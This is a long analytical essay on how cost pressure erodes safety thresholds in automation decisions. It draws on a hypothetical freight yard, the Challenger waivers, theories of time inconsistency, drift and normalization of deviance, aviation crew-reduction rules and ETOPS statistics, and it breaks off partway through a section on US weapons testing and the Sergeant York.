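# When cost savings override safety thresholds in automation decisions

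## What a safety threshold promises, and why cost wears it down

Automation gives a machine a task that people used to do, such as driving a truck or watching a railway line. When the task is dangerous, organizations often state a *safety threshold*, a level of safety or evidence that must be reached before the machine takes over. A *threshold commitment* is a promise, usually public, not to deploy the machine until the threshold is met. Regulators, unions and customers ask for these promises because they can rarely judge the machine themselves, and companies make them because the promises help them win permission. An *override* occurs when a company deploys the machine without meeting the threshold.

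Many commitments require an *equivalent level of safety*, meaning the organization must show that the new arrangement is at least as safe as the one it replaces. This can be expensive because the organization must keep paying for the old arrangement until the evidence is complete.

### A freight yard

Take an invented freight yard where driverless trucks move trailers between the gate and the loading docks. Human spotters watch the lanes and can stop a truck by radio. They are the yard's *backup*, the people or devices that stay in place to catch the automation's failures. The trucks run 200,000 vehicle-hours a year with one serious injury per 100,000 hours, so two injuries in an average year. Removing the spotters would save $500,000 a month. To get the union and the city to accept the trucks, the firm pledges to keep the spotters until it is 95% confident that injuries will not rise without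 them. (How many hours of evidence that takes is a question of statistics.)

The firm collects the whole saving of $6 million a year, while the people who work on foot among the trucks bear most of the risk. A manager whose budget covers the spotters' wages makes the decision, unless the firm has assigned it to someone else.

Now suppose that each serious injury costs the firm $1 million in compensation, insurance and lost time, and that removing the spotters doubles the injury rate. The yard then has four serious injuries a year instead of two. The extra two cost the firm $2 million, so it is still $4 million a year better off. It would lose money only if the rate rose to more than four times its old level, or eight injuries a year. The firm's engineers probably don't expect an increase that large, so waiting looks like a formality that costs $500,000 a month.

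Part of the trouble is that the firm pays for only a share of the harm. If a serious injury costs more than $3 million in total, including the worker's own losses, then doubling the injury rate does more damage than the $6 million saving is worth, yet the firm still comes out ahead. The union agreed to a yard that was no more dangerous, not one that was cheaper on balance. Once the union has consented, the firm saves money by its own accounting if it breaks that condition.

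### Four forms of override

Companies that break a safety pledge seldom say so. They can waive the threshold, rewrite it, declare it met too early or classify the system as outside it. The investigation into the space shuttle *Challenger* accident documented all four. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and its crew of seven died. The case is an analogy, since NASA was not replacing people with a machine, but few organizations have left so full a public record of how they handled their own safety limits. The failure began at a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments and sealed with pairs of rubber O-rings. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights.

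A *waiver* is formal permission to proceed without meeting a requirement that still stands. In June 1985 inspectors opened a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that its primary ring had never sealed and that the backup ring had started to erode. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, a constraint stood until engineers had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy then waived the constraint for every later flight, with six waivers in a row before *Challenger*'s last mission, according to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. The Commission heard testimony that a handwritten note on the tracking document read "constraint can be lifted by project manager." It found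 that the senior officials responsible for the launch knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers.

The program also rewrote its limits on erosion. Nobody had expected any erosion when Mulloy took over. Once it appeared, engineers calculated that erosion could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring. In a test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held pressure, which left a margin of under six percent. Later tests supported 0.125 inches, but the primary ring from the April flight had lost 0.171 inches. A commissioner suggested to Mulloy that the criteria for flight had gone up as the damage went up, and Mulloy agreed.

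Marshall's tracking system also listed the O-ring problem as closed on January 23, 1986, five days before the launch, while engineers were still looking for a fix. Thiokol had proposed the closure. Mulloy testified that the people who ran the system had made the entry by mistake, and that it kept the constraint from coming up as an open item in *Challenger*'s readiness review. A threshold wrongly marked as met offers no more protection than a waived one, and a reviewer is less likely to notice it.

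The reviews also concentrated on anomalies outside the "data base" of earlier flights, so familiar kinds of damage dropped out of the reporting. The constraint came from the nozzle joint. The field joints, one of which failed on *Challenger*, connect the booster's segments and use the same kind of paired seal. According to one Marshall document, the constraint covered all O-ring anomalies, but the tracking report for the field joints listed no such constraint.

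In the freight yard, the same moves would look fairly harmless. A vice president might approve running without spotters through the holiday peak. The firm might decide that 80% confidence is enough, or that an injury is serious only if it means a week in hospital. It might declare success after a quarter without injuries, even though most quarters would have none at the old injury rate. Or it might call the night shift a pilot project and argue that the pledge covered only regular operations.

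Some changes to a threshold are legitimate, and a safety commitment should allow for them. If the yard's records show that half the injured were spotters, struck while walking the lanes, a pledge meant to protect people on foot may be hurting them. The firm ought to reopen the pledge because it has learned something about the risk. A rise in spotters' wages only changes the cost of waiting, and a firm that lowers its threshold for that reason has overridden it, even if it documents the decision carefully. The firm can test a proposed change by asking whether it would make the same change without the saving, and whether it would have tightened the threshold had the evidence pointed the other way. A *technical authority* is the person or office that owns a safety requirement and alone may relax it. It is easier to believe that a revision is honest when that authority has no stake in the saving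 and when the people who consented to the old wording hear about the new one before it takes effect.

The distinction is not always clear, because new evidence can be sound without answering the question the threshold was meant to settle. The tests behind the 0.125-inch figure were real, but they measured how much damage a ring could survive and did not explain why rings were burning at all. According to the Presidential Commission, neither NASA nor Thiokol fully understood before the accident how the joint sealed.

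### Time inconsistency

These promises can fail even when the people who make them are sincere. Three well-known accounts explain how, and the oldest comes from economics. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan when the planner announces it but not after others have acted on it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate the problem with a flood plain. A government would like nobody to build there, and nobody would if people were sure that it would never pay for dams and levees. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the better policy. People can see this in advance, so they build, and the army engineers then build the levees.

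The two-period version of the argument is short. Let π₁ and π₂ be the policies in the two periods, x₁ and x₂ the decisions that other people take, and S the objective that the policymaker wants to maximize. People's decisions depend on policy and on what has gone before: x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂) and x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). A policymaker who waits until the second period and then does what is best takes x₁ as settled and chooses π₂ so that

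(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The best plan seen from the start has to satisfy a longer condition:

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The added term is the effect that the later policy has on what people do now because they expect it. By the second period they have already acted, so the term drops out of the policymaker's reasoning. In the yard, x₁ is the consent of the union and the city, and π₂ is the decision to keep or remove the spotters. Before consent, keeping the spotters makes the project possible. Once the trucks are running, the only comparison left is $6 million against $2 million.

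This can happen without shortsightedness or bad faith. Kydland and Prescott say explicitly that the case against discretion does not depend on policymakers being "stupid or evil," and their policymaker shares society's objective. The yard is a harder case because the firm and the people at risk want different things.

The argument also implies that being able to make a binding promise is worth money to a company, which companies tend to overlook. If the union can work out that the pledge will not survive, it will refuse the trucks and the firm will save nothing. A firm that could bind itself to the pledge would get consent, and the savings later. This depends on the union seeing ahead, at least roughly. A union that takes the pledge at face value will lose its spotters, and the firm will face the consequences only when it wants consent for a second yard.

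Kydland and Prescott recommend rules simple enough that everyone can see a deviation, and institutions that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. For example, they suggest that new policy rules take effect only after a two-year delay. A rule can still specify different actions for different observable conditions. A firm can therefore write the legitimate grounds for revising a safety threshold into its original commitment, while it still has a reason to write them fairly.

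### Drift toward the boundary

Time inconsistency describes a decision, but Jens Rasmussen, who spent decades studying industrial safety at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, was interested in accidents that didn't result from a deliberate decision. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictures an organization's daily work as a point moving inside a space with three boundaries. Beyond one the firm goes bankrupt, beyond another the workload becomes unbearable, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of molecules in a gas. Meanwhile, management pushes away from bankruptcy, and workers look for the way that takes the least effort. Both pressures steadily push the work toward the safety boundary.

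Backups make the drift harder to see. In a plant with several layers of defense, breaking one has no visible effect because the others still hold. How close one person's decision comes to causing an accident depends on which defenses people in other departments have already weakened, and none of them can see all of those changes. Rasmussen's main example is the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. Separate decisions about passenger numbers, truck loads, harbor procedures and schedules, each sensible to the people who made it, had created the conditions for the disaster before anyone on board made a mistake. Rasmussen argues that preventing that mistake would very likely only have delayed the accident until something else triggered it.

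A freight yard could break its pledge in this way without laying off any spotters. One spotter covers two trucks when a colleague is sick, and a month later that is normal. A supervisor raises the speed limit a little. Maintenance cleans the sensors every two weeks instead of every week. Each change would be tolerable on its own, and no document records when the yard stopped meeting the conditions the union agreed to.

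Rasmussen doubts some of the usual remedies. If engineers widen the safety margin, people adapt and use it up. Safety campaigns counter cost pressure, but only while someone keeps them going. He has more hope for identifying the boundary explicitly, making it visible to the people who work near it, and letting them practice handling it. A known boundary can even allow more efficient work than a large margin that erodes unpredictably under pressure.

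### Normalization of deviance

NASA had a clear procedure for deciding on launches and had consistently followed it, the sociologist Diane Vaughan found from original documents in the National Archives. She had begun studying the *Challenger* launch believing it was a case of misconduct. The official report had suggested "amoral, calculating managers," she recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, but she found evidence against this in the documents.

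Vaughan found a *normalization of deviance* at NASA. The agency accepted one O-ring anomaly, then more, until flying with damaged rings was "normal and routine" (Vaughan, 2006, *NASA Revisited*). Each time, a sign of danger appeared, officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk and the shuttle flew. Each review used the outcome of the previous one as its standard, so the standard could move a long way without anybody proposing to change it.

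The warnings were also hard to read at the time. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes signals that were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none; signals that were weak, because the worst cases seemed unlikely to recur; and signals so frequent that they came to look like the machine working as predicted. The engineers worked in what Vaughan calls a culture of production, in which meeting the schedule and budget counted as part of doing the job well. *Production pressure* is the general term for pressure from budget, schedule or rivals on people who make safety decisions. Under this pressure, NASA still stopped flights to repair clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it kept flying with ambiguous ones.

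Senior reviewers could not correct the pattern because they depended on the project engineers for information. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, and it can occur without anyone hiding anything. In February 1985, an 18-page briefing on O-ring damage, which included a warning about cold weather, went up through the reviews. The Presidential Commission found that by the time it reached the top level, it was a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

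The same pattern preceded the breakup of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged shuttles on earlier flights too, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) used Vaughan's phrase to describe the history of both accidents. The pattern also appears outside NASA. *A Systematic Review of Multilevel Influenced Risk-Taking*, which covers helicopters and small airplanes, quotes a pilot on flying in fog and rain for weeks until "you get accustomed to it." The same review describes operators that paid some pilots only if they completed a flight as scheduled.

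Vaughan's account does not rule out the more ordinary explanation, at least for the final night. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers first supported them, then reversed a few hours after hearing the objection. The Presidential Commission concluded that they reversed at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer." Accounts also differ on the data. In the Columbia Magazine account, the engineers did not have enough to persuade NASA that the launch was unsafe. The commission thought anyone who looked could have seen the pattern: rings had suffered damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, and on three of twenty at 66°F or above. On the eve of the launch, managers compared only the flights with damage, which hid the pattern. That habit fits Vaughan's explanation rather well, but it was a failure to analyze data that NASA and Thiokol already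 had.

### Where the accounts differ

*Challenger* easily fits all three accounts. The manager who imposed the constraint could also lift it, which is discretion in Kydland and Prescott's sense. Engineers kept relying on the secondary ring after NASA had officially stopped treating it as a backup, much as Rasmussen would expect. Later writers often merge drift and normalization; *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?*, on patient safety, introduces them under a single heading. They are worth distinguishing because they lead to different predictions about when a commitment fails and what might save it.

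If time inconsistency is at work, the pledge should fail soon after consent becomes hard to withdraw, through a datable decision by people who know they are breaking their promise. Bigger savings should make it fail sooner. Drift should instead appear as many small changes in different departments, most of them unrecorded, with no single date of failure and a good safety record almost to the end. Under normalization, each exception should have a written review that cites the one before, and the people involved should sincerely say that the threshold still holds.

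People may also become less aware over time that they are cutting corners. *Is it safe to conduct interventional research?*, a 2026 paper on hospitals under strain, describes staff who at first know they are doing this and that patients may suffer. Good practice may return if the pressure lifts early, but if it lasts, the workarounds become entrenched. Similarly, a freight yard might make a deliberate exception for one busy season, and two years later nobody might remember that it was an exception.

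The practical difference is clearest with penalties. In the yard, a fine of more than $4 million a year, if it were sure to be imposed, would wipe out the gain from removing the spotters early, even at a doubled injury rate, and a calculating firm would keep its word. The same fine would have much less effect on managers who believe they are complying, and under drift it would probably fall on whoever made the last small change. Those managers need someone outside the project to run independent tests and compare how the yard runs today with the original pledge. An inspector would do little to stop a firm that already knows it is breaking its promise and has worked out that it can afford to.

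The evidence for each account has limits. Kydland and Prescott apply a deductive model to inflation and investment taxes, not to safety. Rasmussen and Vaughan reason mainly from disasters, and no one holds an inquiry when an organization was right to relax a limit. Vaughan acknowledges a version of this problem, noting that after *Columbia* people focused on the reforms that had failed since 1986 and overlooked the mistakes those reforms had prevented. The accounts are therefore better at explaining how a threshold gave way than at estimating how often that happens.

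## Setting a threshold that evidence can fail

A safety threshold restrains a company only if some possible result would count as failing it. The company has to make four decisions before the results come in. It has to choose a measure, such as serious injuries per vehicle-hour, that two people working from the same records would calculate the same way. It needs a baseline, which in the freight yard is one injury per 100,000 hours with the spotters in place. It has to decide how confident it must be that the new arrangement is no worse, because a short trial can look good by luck. And it has to name the consequence of falling short, for example that the spotters stay for another year, because otherwise the manager who pays the spotters decides what a bad result means.

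Real thresholds usually have some of these parts and lack others. Aviation has useful examples because its regulators publish their tests and airlines have been trying for decades to spend less on crews and engines.

### One pilot in the cruise

European rules require two pilots at the controls of a jet airliner, and some long flights carry three or four so they can take turns resting. Travel Tomorrow reports that between 2019 and 2022 the manufacturers Airbus and Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for permission to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. Both would be in the cockpit for takeoff and landing. The industry calls this *extended minimum-crew operations*, or eMCO.

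Letting one pilot fly alone during cruise could save airlines money because some long flights could operate with two pilots instead of three or four, according to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*. Airbus argues instead that pilots could organize their time in the cockpit better. The manufacturers also proposed that pilots with medical conditions or too few flying hours not fly alone, an EASA manager told Reuters in an interview carried in Aviacionaldia's *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023).

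In its terms of reference for the new rules, *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*, EASA required these operations to offer "at least an equivalent level of safety" to today's crews of two or more. It also set conditions, including specially certified aircraft, mental health screening for pilots, and the ability to go back to two pilots at any time unless one was incapacitated. The baseline was clear, but EASA only loosely defined how to measure equivalence, giving no accident rate or level of confidence.

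EASA had already commissioned a study to find out whether the proposal could pass, and the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre had been leading it since late 2022. The researchers first wrote down how two pilots handle each part of a flight, from routine radio calls to engine failures. They then went through the same scenarios with one pilot at the controls and the other asleep, and asked what would have to replace the sleeping pilot. They drew on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment used an Airbus A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and grogginess after waking. The other used an A350 simulator to study how a lone pilot coped with normal flying and with failures. The procedures allowed the resting pilot 150 minutes away from the cockpit.

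European rules already let one pilot nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes, with 20 minutes to recover before taking control. The researchers included those periods in their baseline for normal flying, as a fair comparison required. For several scenarios, they concluded that a lone pilot who needed help would be in much the same situation as a pilot whose colleague was taking such a nap, except that the proposed rest was longer.

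In June 2025, Rutten, Zon and Roelen concluded in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that an equivalent level of safety could not currently be demonstrated because of five hazards.

The second pilot's monitoring of the first was the hardest thing to replace. In an older experiment that simulated subtle incapacitation, the other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, with an average of 90 seconds. Rutten and colleagues used this as the standard for any monitoring device, so at least one part of the threshold was numerical. They found no instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but that may be too late, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

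How often pilots become incapacitated depends heavily on the definition. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) cite 0.45 medical incapacitations per 10 million flight hours in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, a companion study of flights with only one pilot on board. In the project's survey, however, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 hours, which is more than 40,000 times as often. The survey didn't define the term, and the answers probably include plain tiredness. Still, a company that wanted to pass a test on incapacitation could do so largely by choosing a favorable definition.

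The same companion study gives a rough idea of how much a second pilot improves safety. In US accident data from the 1980s, there were 51 incapacitations on scheduled airliners, and in every case the other pilot recovered the aircraft. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. The comparison exaggerates the risk of the Airbus and Dassault proposal, because a second pilot would be asleep a few steps away.

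Fatigue was the second hazard. Four-fifths of the crews in the A320 experiment reported high fatigue during the solo stretch, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The third was *sleep inertia*, the impaired thinking that follows waking, which earlier research suggests can last up to 35 minutes. Pilots found it unrealistic to wait out a fixed recovery period while a colleague handled an emergency, especially if the captain had just woken. If the cabin lost pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask.

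The fourth hazard was the loss of cross-checking. One pilot, alone during a medical emergency in the cabin, chose the wrong diversion airport, and the mistake was noticed only when the other pilot returned. The fifth was the need for toilet breaks. Healthy pilots average a little over two hours between breaks, which is less than the length of the solo stretch. A pilot who could not wait would leave the aircraft to someone who had just woken up.

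Some of the evidence favored single-pilot cruising. When an engine caught fire in the A320 simulator, crews interrupted during a rest performed no worse than crews that had not been resting. Rutten and colleagues did not treat this as proof of equivalence. The experiment had few participants, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit before the fire began. A small experiment can easily miss a real difference, so a study that tested only whether single-pilot cruising was *worse* might have reported no evidence of harm.

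The manufacturers' one fair objection is that the finding took "the current cockpit design" as its reference, as EASA acknowledges, while they were proposing a more capable one. But they had not given the researchers details of several of the systems meant to replace the second pilot, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work. Under a test of equivalent safety, this missing information counted against the proposal, whereas it would have counted in the proposal's favor if the pilots' unions had been required to prove the proposal dangerous.

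The researchers also expected no economic benefit, because they assumed that the legal limits on pilots' duty time would stay the same. Airlines would gain only if regulators also relaxed this separate safety rule to let two pilots work longer days, and the researchers found no sign of such a change.

### What happened to the proposal

In January 2025, before the study came out, EASA moved its target for a decision from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia (2025) in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. In the same update, EASA shifted the work toward a "smart cockpit" that would ease the pilots' workload and monitor their alertness. EASA kept to this plan after the study's finding, and it will reconsider smaller crews only if data from normal two-pilot flights show that these technologies are worthwhile. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists the rulemaking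 task as on hold, under a new title about smart cockpits. Manufacturers were already developing the technology that EASA found missing, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*.

The unions want the proposal dropped. In *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, an August 2025 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) argued that the motive was to cut labor costs and that the proposal would not save money. In December 2026 ITF joined a campaign led by pilots' unions to keep at least two pilots in every passenger cockpit. ITF members had passed a resolution in 2024 against this proposal and any future cut in crews, according to the federation's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

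The unions' specific objections closely match the study's findings, but no evidence could change their overall position. They doubt that anyone could ever reduce the risks to a tolerable level, and the resolution rules out smaller crews whatever the technology. That may be a sensible bargaining position for people who expect a threshold to be weakened once they agree to it. But it sets no threshold for a manufacturer to meet, so it gives the manufacturer no reason to collect better evidence.

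### The flight engineer

Airlines have removed a crew member before. Large airliners of the 1960s and 1970s usually carried a flight engineer, who managed the fuel, electrical and hydraulic systems from a side panel. Manufacturers automated much of this work on newer aircraft such as the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, and airlines wanted crews of two. The main US pilots' union wanted to keep the third crew member. In March 1981 President Reagan appointed a three-member task force to settle the matter, led by John McLucas, a former head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The union agreed to accept its verdict. In July the task force concluded that safety did not justify a third crew member, and Boeing later delivered the 767 with a two-person cockpit.

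The approval also had safety evidence behind it. Airlines had been flying smaller jets such as the DC-9 with two pilots since the mid-1960s, so the task force could compare the accident records of two-person and three-person crews over many years. It found no sign that the third person made flying safer. No such record exists for airliners with only one pilot awake during cruise. That arrangement would also weaken safeguards that remained after the flight engineer left, when two pilots still checked each other's work and one could take over if the other collapsed.

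The union's promise to accept the result also mattered, because it meant both sides had agreed on what would follow from the result before they knew it. Neither the manufacturers nor the unions have done this over eMCO.

### Twin-engine airliners far from an airport

The rules for long flights on two engines come closer to a complete threshold. From 1953, US rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at single-engine speed. On ocean routes, airlines therefore had to fly detours or use aircraft with three or four engines, which cost more to run. The FAA began to allow 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988 for aircraft and airlines that met conditions known as ETOPS (extended-range twin-engine operational performance standards).

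The main measure is the rate at which engines shut down in flight. For 120 minutes the FAA wanted no more than about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours across the world fleet, or one in 20,000 hours. For 180 minutes it wanted no more than 0.02, or one in 50,000 hours.

A short calculation shows why the limit tightens as the distance grows. Let *r* be the shutdown rate per engine-hour and *T* the length of the diversion in hours. If the engines fail independently, the chance per flight hour that one engine stops and the other then stops before landing is about

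2*r* × *rT* = 2*r*²*T*.

At the 120-minute limit, *r* is 0.00005 and *T* is 2, which gives about one double failure in 100 million flight hours. At the 180-minute limit, *r* is 0.00002 and *T* is 3, which gives about one in 400 million, so the calculated risk is lower even though the limit is longer.

The weak point is the assumption that the engines fail independently. Contaminated fuel, or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both engines, can stop both at once. For this reason ETOPS also covers maintenance, crew training, fire suppression and backup electrical power.

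Regulators continue to apply the measure after approval. Under current US rules, an airline tracks its shutdown rate as a 12-month rolling average. If the rate passes a set level, the airline must look for common causes and report to the FAA within 30 days. The FAA can shorten the permitted distance or withdraw permission. In April 2018 it cut the limit from 330 minutes to 140 for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines. Some compressor blades in these engines were prone to crack at high thrust, and after one engine fails, the other must run at high thrust for the whole diversion. A shutdown of the first engine could therefore make the second more likely to fail, which the simple calculation leaves out.

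Withdrawal can take much longer when regulators rely on a condition that they seldom check. The FAA granted exemptions that let trained pilots fly certain Cessna Citation business jets alone, although the jets were certified for two pilots. The policy lasted 40 years and affected about 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026). *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that the FAA ended the exemptions in September 2026 after a review found "widespread non-compliance." According to a summary published with that article, Citations flown by one pilot have twice the accident rate of those flown by two.

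The hardest ETOPS dispute was about the Boeing 777, which entered service in June 1995. An aircraft normally had to fly for a year at 120 minutes before it could qualify for 180. Boeing wanted 180 minutes from the first day, since airlines were buying the 777 to cross oceans. The FAA agreed to accept other evidence instead. Boeing studied the causes of past engine shutdowns and designed against them, ran the engine through 3,000 simulated flights on the ground, and flew a test aircraft through 1,000 flight cycles. The FAA granted 180 minutes about a week before the first passenger flight. Europe's aviation authorities held their airlines to 120 minutes until they had gained experience in service.

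Both sides had a reasonable case. Service experience is a slow way to learn about faults that engineers already know how to prevent, and a year at 120 minutes still exposes passengers to an unproven engine. But some faults appear only after many aircraft have flown in ordinary weather with ordinary maintenance, conditions that a manufacturer's tests cannot fully reproduce. The underlying question was how much evidence is needed to show that a failure rate is low, and simple statistics can answer part of it.

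### The rule of three

Suppose that failures happen at random at a steady rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−λ*n*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent:

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/*n*, or about 3/*n*.

After *n* hours without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n* per hour. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the rate were higher, *n* hours would pass without a failure less than one time in twenty.

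Showing in this way that the 777's rate was below one shutdown in 50,000 engine-hours would take 150,000 engine-hours without a shutdown. Even if all 1,000 test flights had lasted three hours, the two engines would have logged only 6,000 engine-hours. If neither engine had shut down in that time, the tests would show only that the rate was below one in 2,000 engine-hours, or 25 times the limit. The FAA was therefore relying mainly on an engineering argument about why the engines would not fail, and it used the tests to check that argument. This can be a sound basis for approval, but it provides a different kind of confidence than a count of failures does.

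The ordinary ETOPS route does not meet the 95% standard either. The FAA generally looked for 250,000 engine-hours of service. An engine with a shutdown rate exactly at the 180-minute limit would have about five shutdowns in that time, which puts the 95% upper bound on its rate at about twice the limit. Regulators compare the observed average with the limit and accept that some engines will pass by luck. This is easier to defend in ETOPS than elsewhere, because the engines continue to produce data and the regulator can withdraw permission.

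### The freight yard's evidence

The firm needs 300,000 clean hours before the upper bound 3/*n* falls to the freight yard's baseline of one injury per 100,000 hours. At the yard's pace this takes 18 months, during which the spotters' wages total $9 million. After six clean months, with 100,000 hours on record, the bound is still three times the baseline, so the record is compatible with six injuries a year, compared with two at the baseline rate.

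The firm also has to decide what counts as a clean hour. Spotters prevent injuries, so an injury count taken while they are still there cannot alone show how the yard would run without them. The firm has to treat an hour as failed if a spotter stopped a truck that would otherwise have seriously hurt someone. Somebody must judge those cases from the recordings, and it should not be the manager who wants the saving. EASA's plan to try out smart cockpits on flights with two pilots has the same advantage of collecting evidence about the machine while the backup is still in place.

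One failed hour doesn't end the trial, but it makes it longer:

| Failures during the trial | Hours needed for 95% confidence | Time at 200,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 18 months |
| 1 | 474,000 | about 28 months |
| 2 | 630,000 | about 38 months |

The firm should write these extensions into the pledge at the start. If it plans an 18-month trial and then extends it after a failure, it gives itself a second chance to pass by luck. For trucks that are only just as safe as the baseline, the chance of passing rises from 5% to nearly 8%. A firm that extends the trial as often as it likes will have much less than the 95% confidence it promised.

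The test is also hard for the firm to pass. If the trucks without spotters were as safe as the old arrangement, they would have only a 5 percent chance of running 300,000 hours without a failure. At half the old failure rate the chance is 22 percent, and at a tenth of it, 74 percent. A machine usually has to be a good deal better than people for a firm to show, with high confidence and within a reasonable time, that it is no worse.

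For this reason, the firm and the union could agree on a looser test. They might require 95% confidence that the rate has not doubled, which takes 150,000 clean hours, or nine months. Or they might count something more common than serious injuries, such as emergency braking near a person, and get an answer sooner. Counting near misses works only if the ratio of near misses to injuries stays the same, and automation may well change it. Trucks that brake early for every pedestrian but fail to recognize someone crouching could have fewer near misses but more deaths than human drivers. Either change to the test is legitimate if the union accepts it before the trial starts. If the firm proposed it after six clean months, with $500,000 a month at stake, it would be hard to tell from an override.

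### "When we are confident"

Suppose the firm had promised only to keep the spotters until it was confident that the trucks were safe without them. After six months without an injury, the vice president says the firm is confident. The union's statistician replies that the injury rate could still be three times the old one. Both can be right, and the firm has not broken its promise, because it promised only to wait until it was confident, and no injury count could show that it wasn't.

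With this wording, the firm doesn't need most of the overrides that *Challenger* illustrated, because it has no requirement to waive or number to rewrite. It can lower its standard from 95% to 60% without telling anyone, and possibly without noticing. Managers under production pressure may sincerely feel confident sooner because waiting is expensive. An outsider who suspects this has no stated standard to check their claim against. The same problem arises when AI companies promise adequate safeguards in their policies without defining "adequate."

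Firms sometimes have good reasons not to set a numerical threshold. When a technology is new, nobody may know which measure matters, and a badly chosen one can lead people to improve the figure instead of safety. EASA faced this problem with single-pilot cruising and never set an overall accident rate. The proposal could still fail because the agency had committed to comparing it with two-pilot flying as airlines practice it today, and required positive evidence to approve it. Outside researchers then published the scenarios in which that evidence was missing. A freight company that cannot yet choose a rate could similarly list the situations in which spotters now prevent injuries, and keep the spotters until it has shown what will prevent injuries in each situation instead.

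## Testing before buying: automated weapons in US defense procurement

The US Department of Defense can test a weapon under its own conditions before it pays for most of the order, which gives it leverage over its suppliers. Reformers call this principle "fly before you buy." Congress wrote the principle into law and in 1983 created an independent office to oversee the tests.

The law is about *operational testing*, in which ordinary troops use production-standard weapons in realistic conditions. Developmental testing comes earlier, when engineers, often the manufacturer's own, check whether a prototype meets its specifications. A radar can meet every specification and still fail when a tired crew uses it in a dust storm with other radars all around.

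### What the law requires

In 1971 Congress told the Pentagon to start reporting operational test results. The armed services then assigned the tests to commands independent of the weapons' developers, according to the National Academies, but these commands still reported to the chief of their own service. By 1983 lawmakers were hearing that the military had tested missiles against dummy targets that did not resemble Soviet jets. *Test subject*, a magazine feature, quotes Senator William Roth's summary of the prevailing attitude: "Buy it now, Band-Aid it later." The Senate voted 91 to 5 for an independent testing office, according to an August 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren.

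The main rule, in the U.S. Code section *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, is that a major weapon program may not go beyond "low-rate initial production" until its initial operational testing is complete. This small first batch, in many cases a tenth of the planned total, gives testers real production units and lets the factory build up gradually. PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Title 10, §4171*, describes two further rules that limit the manufacturer's influence: contractor employees who worked on a system may not run its operational tests, and computer simulation alone does not count as a test.

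The test office reports to the defense secretary and Congress on whether a weapon is effective and suitable for combat, but the law does not require the weapon to pass. News reports sometimes suggest that it does. CBS News's *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* says that no weapon can go into full production without the office's signoff. But the secretary can approve full production even if the office's report describes serious deficiencies. This happened with the F-35 fighter, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that supports the test office. The first batch of a weapon, made before full-rate production is approved, is supposed to be small, but the F-35's manufacturer had delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft by the time the Pentagon gave that approval in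 March 2024.

The law requires the test but lets officials who may badly want the weapon decide what happens if it fails. An unfavorable report can still stop a program if it reaches someone willing to act on it.

### The Sergeant York

The Army wanted the Sergeant York to protect its tanks from Soviet helicopters, which could fire missiles from several miles away. The vehicle carried two 40mm guns and a radar adapted from the F-16 fighter, all on an old tank chassis. The radar searched for aircraft. A computer classified them, ranked them by threat and aimed the guns, and the gunner decided whether to fire.

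To save time and money, the Army reused existing components and overlapped development with production. It ordered the first production guns in May 1982, although the prototypes had done badly in trials. The radar had trouble telling a hovering helicopter from the trees around it. Press accounts described a demonstration that year at which the guns swung toward a stand full of visiting officers.

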